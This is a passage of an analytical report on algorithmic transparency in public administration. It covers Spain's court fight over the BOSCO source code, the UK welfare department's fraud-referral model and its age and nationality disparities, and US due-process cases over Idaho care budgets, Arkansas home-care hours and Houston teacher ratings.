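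Civio sued, and the government returned to the security argument with two expert reports. One came from the industry ministry official in charge of IT, whose unit ran BOSCO, and the other from the National Cryptologic Centre, which advises the government on protecting its information. In December 2021 a judge ruled against Civio on both intellectual property and security, according to Civio's *Spanish court rejects opening code for automated public decisions* (2022). The National Court upheld that ruling in April 2024, and Civio had to pay 3,500 euros in costs. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) criticises the court for accepting, among other things, that attackers might use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

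The judge in 2021 had given two more reasons for refusing to order the code's release. The judge held that an administrative body, rather than a program, made each decision, so people could challenge a refusal in the usual way. The judge also held that the documents already released showed how BOSCO worked and that it worked correctly, so Civio's claim of errors had no basis.

Neither reason fits the facts well. No official looks at an ordinary application, because a private company enters the data and passes on the answer. The legal scholar Susana de la Sierra, in El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo*, describes BOSCO's result as a step that determines what a private company then does. People contesting a refusal therefore have to use consumer law and can't go to the administrative courts in the usual way. Civio had used the documents to find the errors that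 the judge said had no basis.

### What source code does and does not reveal

The government had a reasonable point about the documents, since they had been enough for Civio to find two errors. It is fair to ask what the code would add.

| Material | What an outsider can learn from it | What it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Functional description | What the designers intended | Mistakes the programmers made in carrying out the design |
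| Test cases | How BOSCO should treat the situations on the list | Situations that nobody thought to test |
| Source code | Every rule, in the order the program applies it | Wrong entries in the official records, and whether this version is the one in use |

The order of the rules can decide a case. Suppose a program first rejects any household with a missing consent form and then approves any household with a large-family certificate. A family with the certificate but no consent form would be rejected, though it would be approved if a programmer swapped the two instructions. The description "BOSCO checks consent and family status" could fit both programs. Someone reading the code would quickly notice the difference, and could look for other groups affected by a mistake in the order.

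Reading the code wouldn't reveal that the tax agency had recorded someone's income wrongly or a supplier had mistyped an identity number. To find those errors, an outsider would need to compare individual results with people's real circumstances, or at least see how often BOSCO refused each type of household.

Civio asked in 2018 for the code then in use, but the Supreme Court ordered the government to provide "the source code" without specifying which version. The 2018 code would help people who were wrongly refused at the time, while the current code would help people applying now.

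### Why the Supreme Court ordered disclosure

The Supreme Court started with Article 105(b) of the Spanish constitution, which gives citizens access to official files and records. The judges called this a constitutional right that people can enforce against the administration, though they confirmed that it isn't one of the constitution's "fundamental rights", which receive special judicial protection. They linked it to the fundamental rights to take part in public affairs, receive information and have effective access to a court. They therefore concluded that any exception must be narrow, and that officials must weigh it against the public interest in each case.

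The judges said that when a program decides who gets a social benefit, people need to be able to check that it follows the law. They called this "algorithmic transparency" and said that it may "on occasion" require access to the source code. BOSCO was such a case because it made decisions automatically, gave no reasons for refusals and could repeat one mistake across thousands of applications. No independent authority inspected programs of this kind. The judges also noted that in 2024 Spain's data protection agency had classed BOSCO's results as automated decisions.

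Although it ordered the code's release, the court rejected Civio's argument that BOSCO was in effect a regulation written in code and therefore had no copyright under Spanish law. It held that BOSCO was an ordinary computer program owned by the state. It also allowed the government to raise grounds in court that the transparency council hadn't accepted.

The judges reasoned that copyright rewards creators and lets them recover their investment, which matters much less when a public body writes a program to meet a legal obligation and doesn't sell it. FSFE (2026), a group that campaigns for free software, calls the ministry's intellectual property claim vague. The court made a similar criticism, finding that a mere risk of unauthorised use couldn't justify refusing access. The government could reduce that risk by requiring the recipient to sign a promise to limit its use of the code or keep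 it confidential.

On security, the Supreme Court couldn't reopen the lower courts' finding that disclosure carried some risk, but it could decide whether that risk justified secrecy. It held that the National Court had assumed it did, without weighing the interests involved. The cryptologic centre had written that disclosure "objectively increases the severity of the vulnerabilities of any computer application". The judges pointed to the word "any" and reasoned that if a risk common to all software were enough, nobody could ever obtain the source code of a public program, and the legislature hadn't written the exception that way.

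They added that the code contains no applicants' data, and that openness can improve security because outsiders may find weaknesses before attackers use them. They cited Radar COVID, Spain's contact-tracing app, whose code the government had published.

The court annulled the council's decision and ordered the state to give Civio the code. It didn't order publication or include any of the suggested confidentiality conditions, so it is unclear whether the ministry may insist on them. If the ministry did, Civio could look for errors, but other programmers might not be able to check its findings. Civio had also asked, as a fallback, for only the part of the code that makes the decision. Because the court ordered full access, it didn't need to say when an agency must release part of a program.

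### The case for keeping the code secret

The government's argument was stronger than the cryptocurrency example suggested. BOSCO connects to tax and social security records and handles information about disability and gender violence. According to the IT official's report, an attacker who studied the code might find a flaw that nobody else knew about, including the makers of the ministry's security software. Their products might then not detect the attack, which would give the attacker time to reach other databases.

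The possible harms are also unequal, because a family that BOSCO wrongly refuses can claim again, but a woman whose violent former partner learns where she lives can't make that information private again. Secrecy can be useful as an extra layer of protection, although most security engineers would say that a system shouldn't depend on it for its safety. The government also can't withdraw the code once it's published.

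The National Court had accepted that attackers might use BOSCO to reach other databases. The Supreme Court didn't fully answer this concern, saying that the risk was confined to awarding the discount. Radar COVID is also an imperfect comparison, because it kept contact records on people's phones and had no link to the tax agency.

As with SyRI, though, the government had alternatives to complete secrecy. The rules that decide who qualifies are usually separate from the code that logs in to other databases, and the ministry never explained why it couldn't release the rules alone. It could also have shown Civio the code in confidence, without revealing it to attackers. If BOSCO does contain a flaw that would expose victims of violence, attackers might find it by probing the system even without the source code, so the ministry has good reason to pay independent testers to look for it first.

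### How far the judgment reaches

The court gave Civio a right to the source code of one program and said that others may require disclosure "on occasion". Civio overstated the ruling in writing that it now applies to any program used by public administrations that affects citizens. An agency could argue that its program is different because it only advises officials, because it gives reasons for its results, or because an attack on it would do more damage. A private supplier's rights, the ground for refusal in Telangana, would also weigh more heavily than the state's copyright. De la Sierra points out that the court did not review any individual refusal. A household that BOSCO wrongly turned down would still have to bring its own complaint.

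The judgment is harder to apply to machine learning. The judges defined an algorithm as a finite, ordered set of operations, and source code as its translation into a programming language. These definitions fit BOSCO well. Its code is supposed to restate the law, so a reader can compare the two. A model that predicts fraud has no legal text to restate. If it is as simple as the French one, its published numbers show the effect of each variable. But the behaviour of a large neural network depends mostly on its weights, so reading its code wouldn't show whether it treats widows unfairly.

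A court that followed the judgment's purpose rather than its definitions could still order useful disclosure about a trained model. The judges wanted citizens to have the information they need to understand a system and check whether it follows the law. For a trained model, that would probably mean the training data or a description of it, the learned weights, error rates for different groups, and the chance to run tests. Claimants could start with a 2022 equality law the judges quoted, which tells public bodies to favour transparency about training data and possible bias where technically feasible. This is so far only a possible extension of the judgment, because the BOSCO case didn't raise the question.

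### What has happened since

In August 2026, Civio's page of case documents, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, listed nothing later than the judgment. It included the functional description and the test cases but not the code. Neither Civio nor the ministry appears to have announced that the code has been handed over, so it isn't clear whether the government has complied or on what terms.

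Civio is preparing to use the ruling against other agencies. The Digital Freedom Fund, which pays for lawsuits about digital rights, has granted Civio 25,000 euros to request information on algorithms, including ones used in social security and the public employment services (Vink, 2026, *Hidden automated decisions for social services*). Civio plans to record which agencies refuse and their arguments for refusing, then take two or three cases to court.

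The Madrid city government's anti-fraud office called the judgment especially relevant to disputes over requests for source code (Ayuntamiento de Madrid, 2025). The transparency council had already begun to favour access to algorithms in its decisions from 2024, and it withdrew from the Supreme Court case instead of defending its own refusal.

### Did the claim of safety deflect the courts?

The government first made the claim to the transparency council, which dismissed it because the government gave no explanation. It then repeated the claim in two courts, supported by expert evidence, and the IT official answered questions at a hearing. The claim was plausible as a general statement about breaches, but the government identified no particular weakness in BOSCO. It also relied on the claim instead of weighing the risk against the public interest in checking the program, which the transparency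 law required.

Both courts then refused access, partly on security grounds, which is strong evidence of deflection. But public security is an exemption in the transparency law, so the judges would have had to consider it whatever words the government used. The National Court said intellectual property alone was enough to dismiss the appeal, so Civio would probably have lost in 2024 even without the security reports. The security claim contributed to the delay, but the evidence doesn't show that it added years.

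The assurance that an administrative body took each decision probably did more to limit what the courts examined. It made BOSCO look like an office tool, and the National Court then treated the lawfulness of the checking procedure as outside the case. The Supreme Court examined the procedure and found that suppliers simply followed the program's answer. It also used the government's description of BOSCO as merely auxiliary against the government, reasoning that an attack on such a minor tool would do limited damage.

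## The United Kingdom: the assurance that a human always decides

Spain's lower courts were slow to examine BOSCO partly because the government said that an administrative body made each decision. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the country's welfare benefits, gives a similar assurance about a machine learning model that looks for fraud in requests for benefit advances. In its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department wrote that "there is always a human intervention and decision" and called this the "ultimate safeguard".

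The assurance is true of refusals, since an employee decides whether to turn down a request that the model has flagged. But no employee chooses which requests the model flags.

### How the model selects requests

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age with little or no income. New claimants wait weeks for their first payment, and those who can't manage until then can ask for an advance, which they later repay. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion.

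Fraudsters began targeting advances soon after the department let people apply for them online. In 2020 the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits the government for Parliament, reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent requests over 18 months, worth £98 million to £147 million (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). The department introduced the model, which works in real time, in 2021.

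1. A claimant asks for an advance, and the Universal Credit system sends details of the claim to the model.
2. The model estimates the probability that the request is fraudulent. The department trained it on the outcomes of past requests.
3. If the probability is high enough, the system refers the request to an employee. It approves other requests automatically, unless another fraud control stops them.
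4. The employee reviews the evidence and approves or declines the request. Someone whose request the employee declines can ask again, and the refusal doesn't end the underlying benefit claim.

The employee doesn't see the score or know that the model made the referral. The department also sends staff a random sample of requests that the model rated low risk, so they can't assume that everything they receive is suspicious. This is a better design than the French one, in which officers work from a list ranked by score, because people tend to defer to a computer's judgment and hiding the score prevents that. The drawback is that the employee can't tell a claimant that a model picked out the request.

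The department can also use the random sample to measure the model. It reports that staff found fraud 2.9 times as often in requests the model flagged as in the random sample. It did not publish the two rates behind this ratio. A ratio of about 3 could mean that staff found fraud in 3% of flagged requests and 1% of randomly selected ones, or in 60% and 20%.

### Older claimants and foreigners

Tech Monitor reported that officials once told MPs the department's AI was biased but still in the early stages of learning. When an MP asked in 2024 what the biases were, a minister replied that screening "has not identified any areas of concern" and promised to publish the outcomes that summer, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, later obtained an internal analysis through a freedom of information request. It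 showed "statistically significant" disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The department said it had no immediate concerns of unfair treatment. A disparity isn't always unfair, so the minister's reply may have been defensible, but the MP couldn't have learned from it that there were any disparities.

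The department published a full assessment in July 2025. It compared how often the model referred each group's requests, and how often staff then refused the referred requests. In the table, 1 means a group fared the same as the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Referral by the model | Refusal by staff after referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
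| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 for people over 65 matters less than the results for people aged 55 to 65 and for non-UK nationals, because people over 65 can rarely claim Universal Credit and made only 0.1% of the requests.

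Suppose the model refers 1% of requests from people aged 35 to 44, and 1% from UK nationals, and that staff refuse 30% of the requests it refers. (Both percentages are invented, since the department published only ratios.) Out of 10,000 requests from each group, staff would check 100, refuse 30 and pay 70 after a needless check. Out of the same number from people aged 55 to 65, they would check 280, refuse about 49 and pay 231. For non-UK nationals, they would check 227, refuse 66 and pay 161.

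231 ÷ 70 = 3.3 times as many needless checks for people aged 55 to 65

161 ÷ 70 = 2.3 times as many for non-UK nationals

The model's referrals were right about as often for foreign claimants as for UK nationals, a comparison missing from the French figures on single parents. But the model wrongly flagged a much larger share of all foreign claimants than of all UK claimants, which is the measure Amsterdam used. Older claimants fared worse on both measures.

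The software alone determines the referral figures, but the refusal figures also depend on employees' judgment. If an employee wrongly refuses a genuine request, perhaps because the applicant's documents are unfamiliar, the department counts the referral as correct. Amsterdam checked its caseworkers for bias, whereas the department assumes in its analysis that its employees' refusals are correct.

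In the summary of its assessment, the department reported "minimal concerns" of discrimination. Further down, it acknowledged that the evidence suggested the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" for older groups, and promised to retrain the model. Someone who read only the summary would learn about the retraining but might think it was routine maintenance.

### What the department could not measure

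The Equality Act 2010 protects nine characteristics, including race, sex and disability. The department measured only age. It asks claimants about the others in an optional questionnaire, but fewer than 70% of the people the model flagged had given usable answers, and the department doesn't analyse data below that threshold. The threshold is sound statistical practice, because people who skip the questions may differ from those who answer.

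According to Trendall, Amnesty International told the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, that the department "may have effectively created algorithmic systems that are untestable for discrimination". "Untestable" is too strong, since the department could survey a random sample of flagged claimants and try to get a high response rate.

The department also wrote that nationality "is not a protected characteristic", and so presented the result for foreigners as useful background. This is misleading because the act protects race and defines race to include nationality. The department therefore has a legal duty to consider the difference of 2.27 between UK and other nationals. Some differences may be justified, but the department would need to justify them.

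The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens living in the UK, asked whether nationality was a risk factor in the model. Officials showed its staff classified material during a visit, and IMA (2026) reports that the authority was assured that "nationality, or similar" was not a factor. The authority did not rely only on the department's word, and its conclusion may be right, but it doesn't explain why the model refers foreigners so much more often. A model can do that without using nationality if it uses circumstances that are more common among foreigners. The French model came to concentrate on single parents in the same way.

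### Why it matters in law who decides

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of the European rules on automated decisions with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Article 22A defines the decisions they cover as significant ones taken without meaningful human involvement. Article 22B tightly restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other personal data, the new rules allow automated decisions much more freely than the European rules do.

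The main protection is in Article 22C, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A public body that takes a significant automated decision must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that none of these duties applies if a human is meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome.

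Article 22D lets the responsible minister make regulations that define which kinds of case do or don't count as having meaningful human involvement. Parliament has to approve the regulations, but the government proposing them is also one of the largest users of automated decision-making systems.

The department has a good argument that the refusals of advances fall outside Article 22C. Its employees review the evidence themselves and never see the score, so they can't simply be approving it. In the *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice treated a score as the decision because a lender relied on it heavily. The UK's courts also no longer have to follow new rulings from that court.

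The referral is harder to classify because the software makes it alone. Its main effect is delay. The department reports that referred claimants whose requests staff approve get the money a median of one day later than others. A court might not consider one day significant, but it might think differently about someone without money for food who waited much longer. The median doesn't show how many people waited that long.

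### The Tameside duty

An older rule of English public law applies whoever, or whatever, takes the decision. In 1976 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled on a dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out plans to replace them. Teachers were threatening not to cooperate with selecting pupils, so the minister doubted that the council could do it in time, but he hadn't found out whether it could manage without them. Lord Diplock held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

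Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, these reasonable steps should include checking whether the system is suitable and reliable, and that officials should inquire further the more they rely on it. This would cover the decisions that Article 22C leaves out.

The duty would fill only part of the gap. Later cases established that the authority mostly decides how far to inquire, and courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with what it had found out. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is demanding enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because officials who depend on a system may need information about its reliability to decide rationally. Either way, claimants need to know that a model was involved before they can complain that nobody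 checked it, and the Tameside duty doesn't require anyone to tell them.

The duty is awkward to apply to an individual refusal because the department's reviews are blind, and an employee who doesn't know about the model can't investigate its reliability. The duty would have to fall on the senior officials who chose to use the model. They have made some inquiries, including the control sample and the fairness analysis, and would probably meet the current standard.

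### What the police had to find out for themselves

The Court of Appeal had already asked more of a public body in August 2020, in a face recognition case that involved a different duty. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, had challenged South Wales Police's use of cameras that scanned faces in a crowd and compared them with a watchlist. The High Court rejected his claim in 2019, but the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal on three grounds. The rules gave officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, the force's data protection assessment was flawed, and the force had not met its duty as a public authority, under section 149 of the Equality Act, to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination.

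The force had relied on three things to show that the system was not biased.

| What the force relied on | What the Court of Appeal answered |
|---|---|
| The supplier's evidence that it had trained the software on a balanced range of faces | The supplier kept the details confidential, which was understandable, but the force couldn't pass its own duty to a supplier |
| An officer's review of the alerts, which found no sign of bias | The system immediately deleted the faces that triggered no alert, so nobody knew the make-up of the crowd |
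| A human check of each match before officers acted | The duty governs how an authority goes about its decisions, and people also make mistakes when identifying faces |

To illustrate the second answer, suppose 50,000 white people and 1,000 black people walk past the cameras, and the system wrongly flags 90 of the white people and 10 of the black people. The system wrongly flags fewer black people, but its error rate for them is 1%, more than five times the 0.18% rate for white people.

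The court held that the force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent checks, that the software wasn't biased. It did not find that the software was biased. The judges accepted that the duty doesn't require the impossible, but they wanted an authority using new and controversial technology to do everything reasonable to check for bias.

In the Bridges case, the High Court gave weight to the assurance of a human check, but a higher court examined it more closely. A human check can reduce the harm from a biased system, but it isn't evidence that the authority has looked for the bias. The DWP has done considerably more than the Welsh force, since it knows how its model treats different age groups and nationalities. On sex, and on aspects of race other than nationality, its position is closer to that of the police. A court would have to decide whether relying on an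 optional questionnaire was all that the DWP could reasonably do.

Claimants and judges would also need someone who can examine the model. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, proposes periodic audits of the government's AI systems, including expert technical evidence that courts could use when reviewing those systems.

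### The public register

The UK government has run a public register of algorithmic tools since 2021, under what it calls the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Departments largely ignored it until the government made publication mandatory in 2024. Trendall counted 125 entries in April 2026. All but nine had been published since the start of 2025, and 12 came from the Department for Work and Pensions.

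Nobody outside the government can easily tell how many tools are missing from the register, which has 125 entries. Mackenzie-Gray Scott reports that public bodies have signed more than 1,500 AI contracts, worth 3.35 billion pounds. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a contract may cover several tools that belong on the register or one that doesn't need to be there. Still, the register seems far from complete, with so few entries for a whole state. An audit like the Dutch one, which compared the tools that public bodies reported with those they had registered, would give a better answer.

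DWP's entry for the advances model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, appeared in December 2025, more than four years after the department began using the model. It usefully describes the model's purpose and the human review. But the department withheld 17 fields, including those on the data it used to train the model, how it cleaned the data and who shares it. It cited an exemption in the freedom of information law for material that could help criminals.

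The redactions include the model's name and version, although the entry is called "Universal Credit Advances Model". They also include the scale of use, although the department has published the number of advances. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch, says that the model scores almost a million requests a year. A fraudster would gain little from any of these details, and somebody seems to have applied the exemption to whole groups of fields without considering each one.

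Someone who requests a document under the freedom of information law can appeal to the Information Commissioner if officials misuse an exemption. The register uses the same exemptions but offers no such appeal, because publication rests on a government instruction, not a statute. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that departments risk "marking their own homework". Anyone who wants to contest a redaction has to make a separate information request for the same material. Big Brother Watch says the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

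### The case for secrecy and efficiency

Before the model, every new claimant had to attend an appointment to verify their circumstances before receiving an advance. Now most people get the money on the day they ask, which helps those with nothing to live on. The department argues that asking everyone for full evidence would slow down honest claimants and that checking nobody would encourage theft. The model lets the department find as much fraud as random checks would while checking about a third as many people.

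The department defends secrecy as the Dutch State did with SyRI, by arguing that disclosure would help people game the system. A minister refused to publish the results of trials of the model because they contained information that fraudsters could use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*. The argument is stronger here than in the Netherlands, because organised fraudsters can submit many invented claims and adjust them to suit a known model, whereas a real household can't easily change its circumstances. But as with SyRI, it doesn't justify withholding the numbers of people flagged and refused.

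The department's figures weakened the efficiency argument. In December 2025 its top official, Peter Schofield, wrote to the Public Accounts Committee that the model had directly saved less than 5 million pounds in three years, through about 7,000 requests that staff refused. Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, argued that the department's controls as a whole had prevented much more fraud. This is plausible, because fraudsters who expect checks may not try. Trendall notes that the department wouldn't say whether the model had saved more than it cost.

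The department also credits the model with having "contributed to more than halving" advances fraud. Schofield's figures put this fraud at 20 to 85 million pounds in 2021–22 and at 0 to 60 million in 2024–25. The midpoint fell by 43%, and the ranges overlap. The claim holds only if the 2024–25 figure is compared with the NAO's 2020 figure, which comes to 65 to 98 million pounds a year and used a narrower definition. Schofield acknowledged that the department had no programme of random checks to measure the rate of fraud exactly.

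### A new model for reviewing existing claims

In July 2025 the department said the advances model was the only one it had deployed at scale. The NAO had found it piloting similar models for claimants' partners, self-employment, savings and housing, according to UKAuthority, a public sector technology news site. The auditors recorded that caseworkers reviewed every flagged claim and that the department made no automated decisions.

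The department's next use of AI may affect more people's regular income. It checks existing Universal Credit awards through Targeted Case Reviews, which can find overpayments, underpayments or fraud, as the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains. In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that the department did not use algorithmic risk scoring to select these cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024). By November 2026 it was testing an AI model to do this and said that staff would make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Researchers warned that the change might disadvantage some claimants.

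Going without a monthly payment is harder than going without an advance, so the quality of the human review matters more in the new system. Here too, the department could keep reviewers unaware of the score by mixing in claims chosen at random. Before it extends the test, it could also publish the share of each group's reviews that find nothing wrong.

### Who heard the assurance, and what they did with it

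The department has given this assurance to claimants, journalists and MPs, in the register and in its fairness assessment. "Always" is literally wrong, because the system approves most advances without human review, though nobody is likely to complain about that. The assurance is accurate for refusals, and the blind review makes the human decision more than a formality. But it does not cover how the system selects claims for review, where the measured disparities arise.

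The NAO repeated the assurance but still raised questions about the models. The Public Accounts Committee, which had repeatedly raised concerns about the effects on legitimate claims, wasn't satisfied either. In 2023 the department wrote to the committee about what the department would publish on protected groups (Schofield, 2023, in *TM26*). The savings figures came out because the committee pressed for them. In July 2026 the department sent the committee an assessment of the model's effectiveness (DWP, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). That autumn the committee also opened an inquiry covering fraud and the department's use of innovation (Public Accounts Committee, *DWP follow-up*, 2026), so it can ask about the new test. Progress took years, but secrecy explains the delay better than the assurance does.

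Ben Spencer, an individual Conservative MP, had less success when he asked in October 2026 how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion the department had upheld, and what the rates were for each protected characteristic. Lilian Greenwood replied for the department that it did not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The rest of the answer was about extra staff, new powers and falling fraud.

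The answer may be literally true, because the model refers requests for advances to an employee for review. The word "directly" seems to be justified by that review, which comes before any investigation. But Spencer received the assurance instead of any figures, and didn't even learn that some of them, including the 7,000 refusals and the disparities by age, were already on the government's website. This is clearly deflection, but its effect is limited because Spencer can ask again about "advances" and "reviews".

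## The United States: objective formulas in court and "unbiased AI" in federal purchasing

British officials defend their fraud model by saying that an employee makes the final decision. Some American public bodies have argued nearly the opposite, that a formula is fairer than an employee's judgment. Arkansas replaced nurses' decisions about home care with what it called an "objective tool". Houston's school district wanted a "data driven" way to rate teachers, and Idaho defended the statistics behind a program that set disabled adults' care budgets. The people affected sued in all three places and mostly won. The legal grounds differed from case to case, and they determined what officials could do next.

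### Idaho's budgets for disabled adults

Medicaid is health insurance for people on low incomes, paid for jointly by the federal government and the states. Idaho uses it to support about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who qualify for institutional care but live at home or in the community. Each year the state sets a limit on what each person's care can cost.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho described how the state did this. An assessor interviewed the person and usually a relative or guardian, filled in a form of about six pages on needs such as feeding and mobility, and typed the answers into a computer program. The program started from a fixed sum and adjusted it for each answer. One woman's fixed sum for 2011–12 was $24,476.75. The program subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which made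 $30,167.94 before further adjustments.

In July 2011 the state changed the fixed sum and the weights, and many budgets fell. Officials told people their new budgets but not why they had dropped, according to the legal research site Midpage.

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states to take a person's property without due process of law, and courts have held that property includes benefits a person already receives. Procedural due process requires officials to tell people why they are losing something and to give them a real chance to object. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that judges should decide how much procedure is enough by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden on the government.

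The risk of a mistake in Idaho was high. The state started with 3,512 past records to build its program but discarded about 1,300 with obvious errors. Another 643 had identity numbers that matched nobody in its systems, and one record showed a budget of $24 million. The software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the total. (The judge said that 66% went unused, which seems to leave out the 1,300 discarded first.) The state replied that the sample was still large enough to be statistically sound, which might be true if the errors had been random, but one region was substantially under-represented because of a change in its record-keeping.

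State officials estimated that the program set inadequate budgets for 10% to 15% of people, or roughly 360 to 540 of them. They pointed out that the average person spent less than the budget allowed, but the judge, B. Lynn Winmill, replied that this didn't help those whose budgets were too small. Before the state abolished manual reviews, staff had raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. That figure probably overstates the error rate, since people with inadequate budgets had more reason to seek a review, but it shows that the reviews were useful.

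Copyright made errors harder to prove. Assessors scored people's abilities and behaviour in a booklet of about 20 pages, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. People could look at the questions and answers but couldn't copy them or use the booklet at an appeal hearing. An executive of the publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, said copying would cost the company money and confidentiality stopped people from preparing for the test. Winmill held that the ban violated due process. He suggested the state could protect the publisher by releasing only the relevant pages, under a confidentiality order.

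Winmill also held that the program was unreliable enough to violate due process. He gave the state 90 days to produce plans to improve and regularly test it, give people who appeal access to the booklet, define the standard for a budget increase, and find each person a suitable representative. He did not bar the state from using a formula. In a partial settlement, the state agreed to let the public inspect and copy its budget methods.

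According to the ACLU of Idaho's page on *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state has yet to put a fair new system in place, despite a 2016 settlement that required one. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside official, to speed up the work.

### Arkansas's home care hours

Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of help a disabled Medicaid recipient needed with tasks such as bathing and eating, up to 56 a week in one programme. From January 2016 they still asked more than 280 questions, but an algorithm set the hours. It sorted each person into one of 23 groups with a fixed allowance, according to *ARChoices*, a guide by Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented the recipients. In May 2016 the state found that the change had cut the hours of 47% of recipients, about 4,000 people. Recipients who later sued said they had gone without food and remained in soiled clothing, according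 to Midpage.

Legal Aid's lawyers found that the department couldn't explain the cuts. Its senior officials testified that they didn't understand the algorithm and knew of nobody there who could explain it. The department also admitted losing the data it had used to set the hours. In a federal trial, the department's software and the founder of the grouping system produced different results for the same client.

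In November 2016, the federal judge in *Jacobs v. Gillespie* ordered the department to send recipients notices that explained each cut in plain terms, with specific references to the algorithm and the person's health. Like the Idaho ruling, the decision rested on due process, and it left the algorithm in use.

Seven recipients then sued in state court over how the department had adopted the algorithm. Arkansas, like the federal government, requires notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which agencies publish notice of a proposed rule and let the public comment before they adopt it. This lets people object before a system affects them, and it alerts legislators. The department had published a notice about merging two care programmes, but according to the plaintiffs, the notice did not mention the new way of allocating hours. The department argued that it had substantially complied with the law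 and that recipients knew about the change anyway.

The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order for the seven plaintiffs in 2017. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the department on 14 May 2018 from using the algorithm for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly.

The department got around the order within days by proposing the same formula as an emergency rule, which doesn't require public notice, and a legislative subcommittee cleared it that Thursday, as the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *Care-hours algorithm favored* (2018). Griffen suspended the emergency rule and held the department in contempt. In 2019 the state Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding because the department had adopted the emergency rule lawfully, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services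 v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

Griffen's orders also caused delays for people who needed care. By June 2018 the department had 870 unprocessed applications and 1,360 overdue assessments, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. But the delay gave legislators time to look more closely, and in September they rebuffed the permanent rule. One legislator, Miller, had lost care hours because of the algorithm and opposed assessing anyone with it "because it sucks", the newspaper reported.

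In January 2019 the state replaced the algorithm with another. In *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit considered the cases of three people who had received 30 to 33 hours of care a week. The state had reduced two people's hours and ended the third's care. It had also stopped their benefits while they appealed, which it conceded was a mistake. The court refused to give the officials immunity. The state then settled for almost $500,000 and agreed to give better notice of the reasons for cuts, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Medicaid Home-Based Care*.

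### Houston's teacher ratings

In 2011–12 Houston's school district began rating teachers partly by a score called EVAAS, licensed from the software company SAS. The score compared the growth in test results among a teacher's students with the state average. SAS divided the score by its standard error, a measure of how much it might vary by chance, and used the result to sort teachers into five categories. A result below −2 meant "well below" average.

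In an invented example, two teachers' students both fall 3 points short of average growth, but one teacher's score has a standard error of 1.4 and the other's 1.6.

−3 ÷ 1.4 = −2.14 (well below)

−3 ÷ 1.6 = −1.88 (below)

Only the first teacher would be in the lowest category. That mattered because the district wanted to remove at least 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It reported removing 20% to 25% of them in each of the next three years.

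In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas said that SAS treated its equations and code as trade secrets and withheld them even from the school district. The district didn't check the scores or hire anyone to check them. It admitted that mistakes could occur but refused to recalculate an individual teacher's score, because SAS would charge to rerun the analysis for the whole district and other teachers' scores might change. Judge Stephen Smith concluded that teachers couldn't verify their own scores without the data behind everyone else's. The teachers' expert had much more access to the code than any teacher and still couldn't reproduce the scores.

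Smith relied on a 1982 case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests and couldn't retest the samples, which no longer existed. The appeals court there had held that a description of the laboratory's methods was not enough. Houston also argued that a hearing officer could treat the score as one factor among several. Smith didn't believe that an officer could freely disregard a score that the district itself used to identify ineffective teachers. He examined this assurance of human judgment much as the UK's Court of Appeal examined the one given by the Welsh police.

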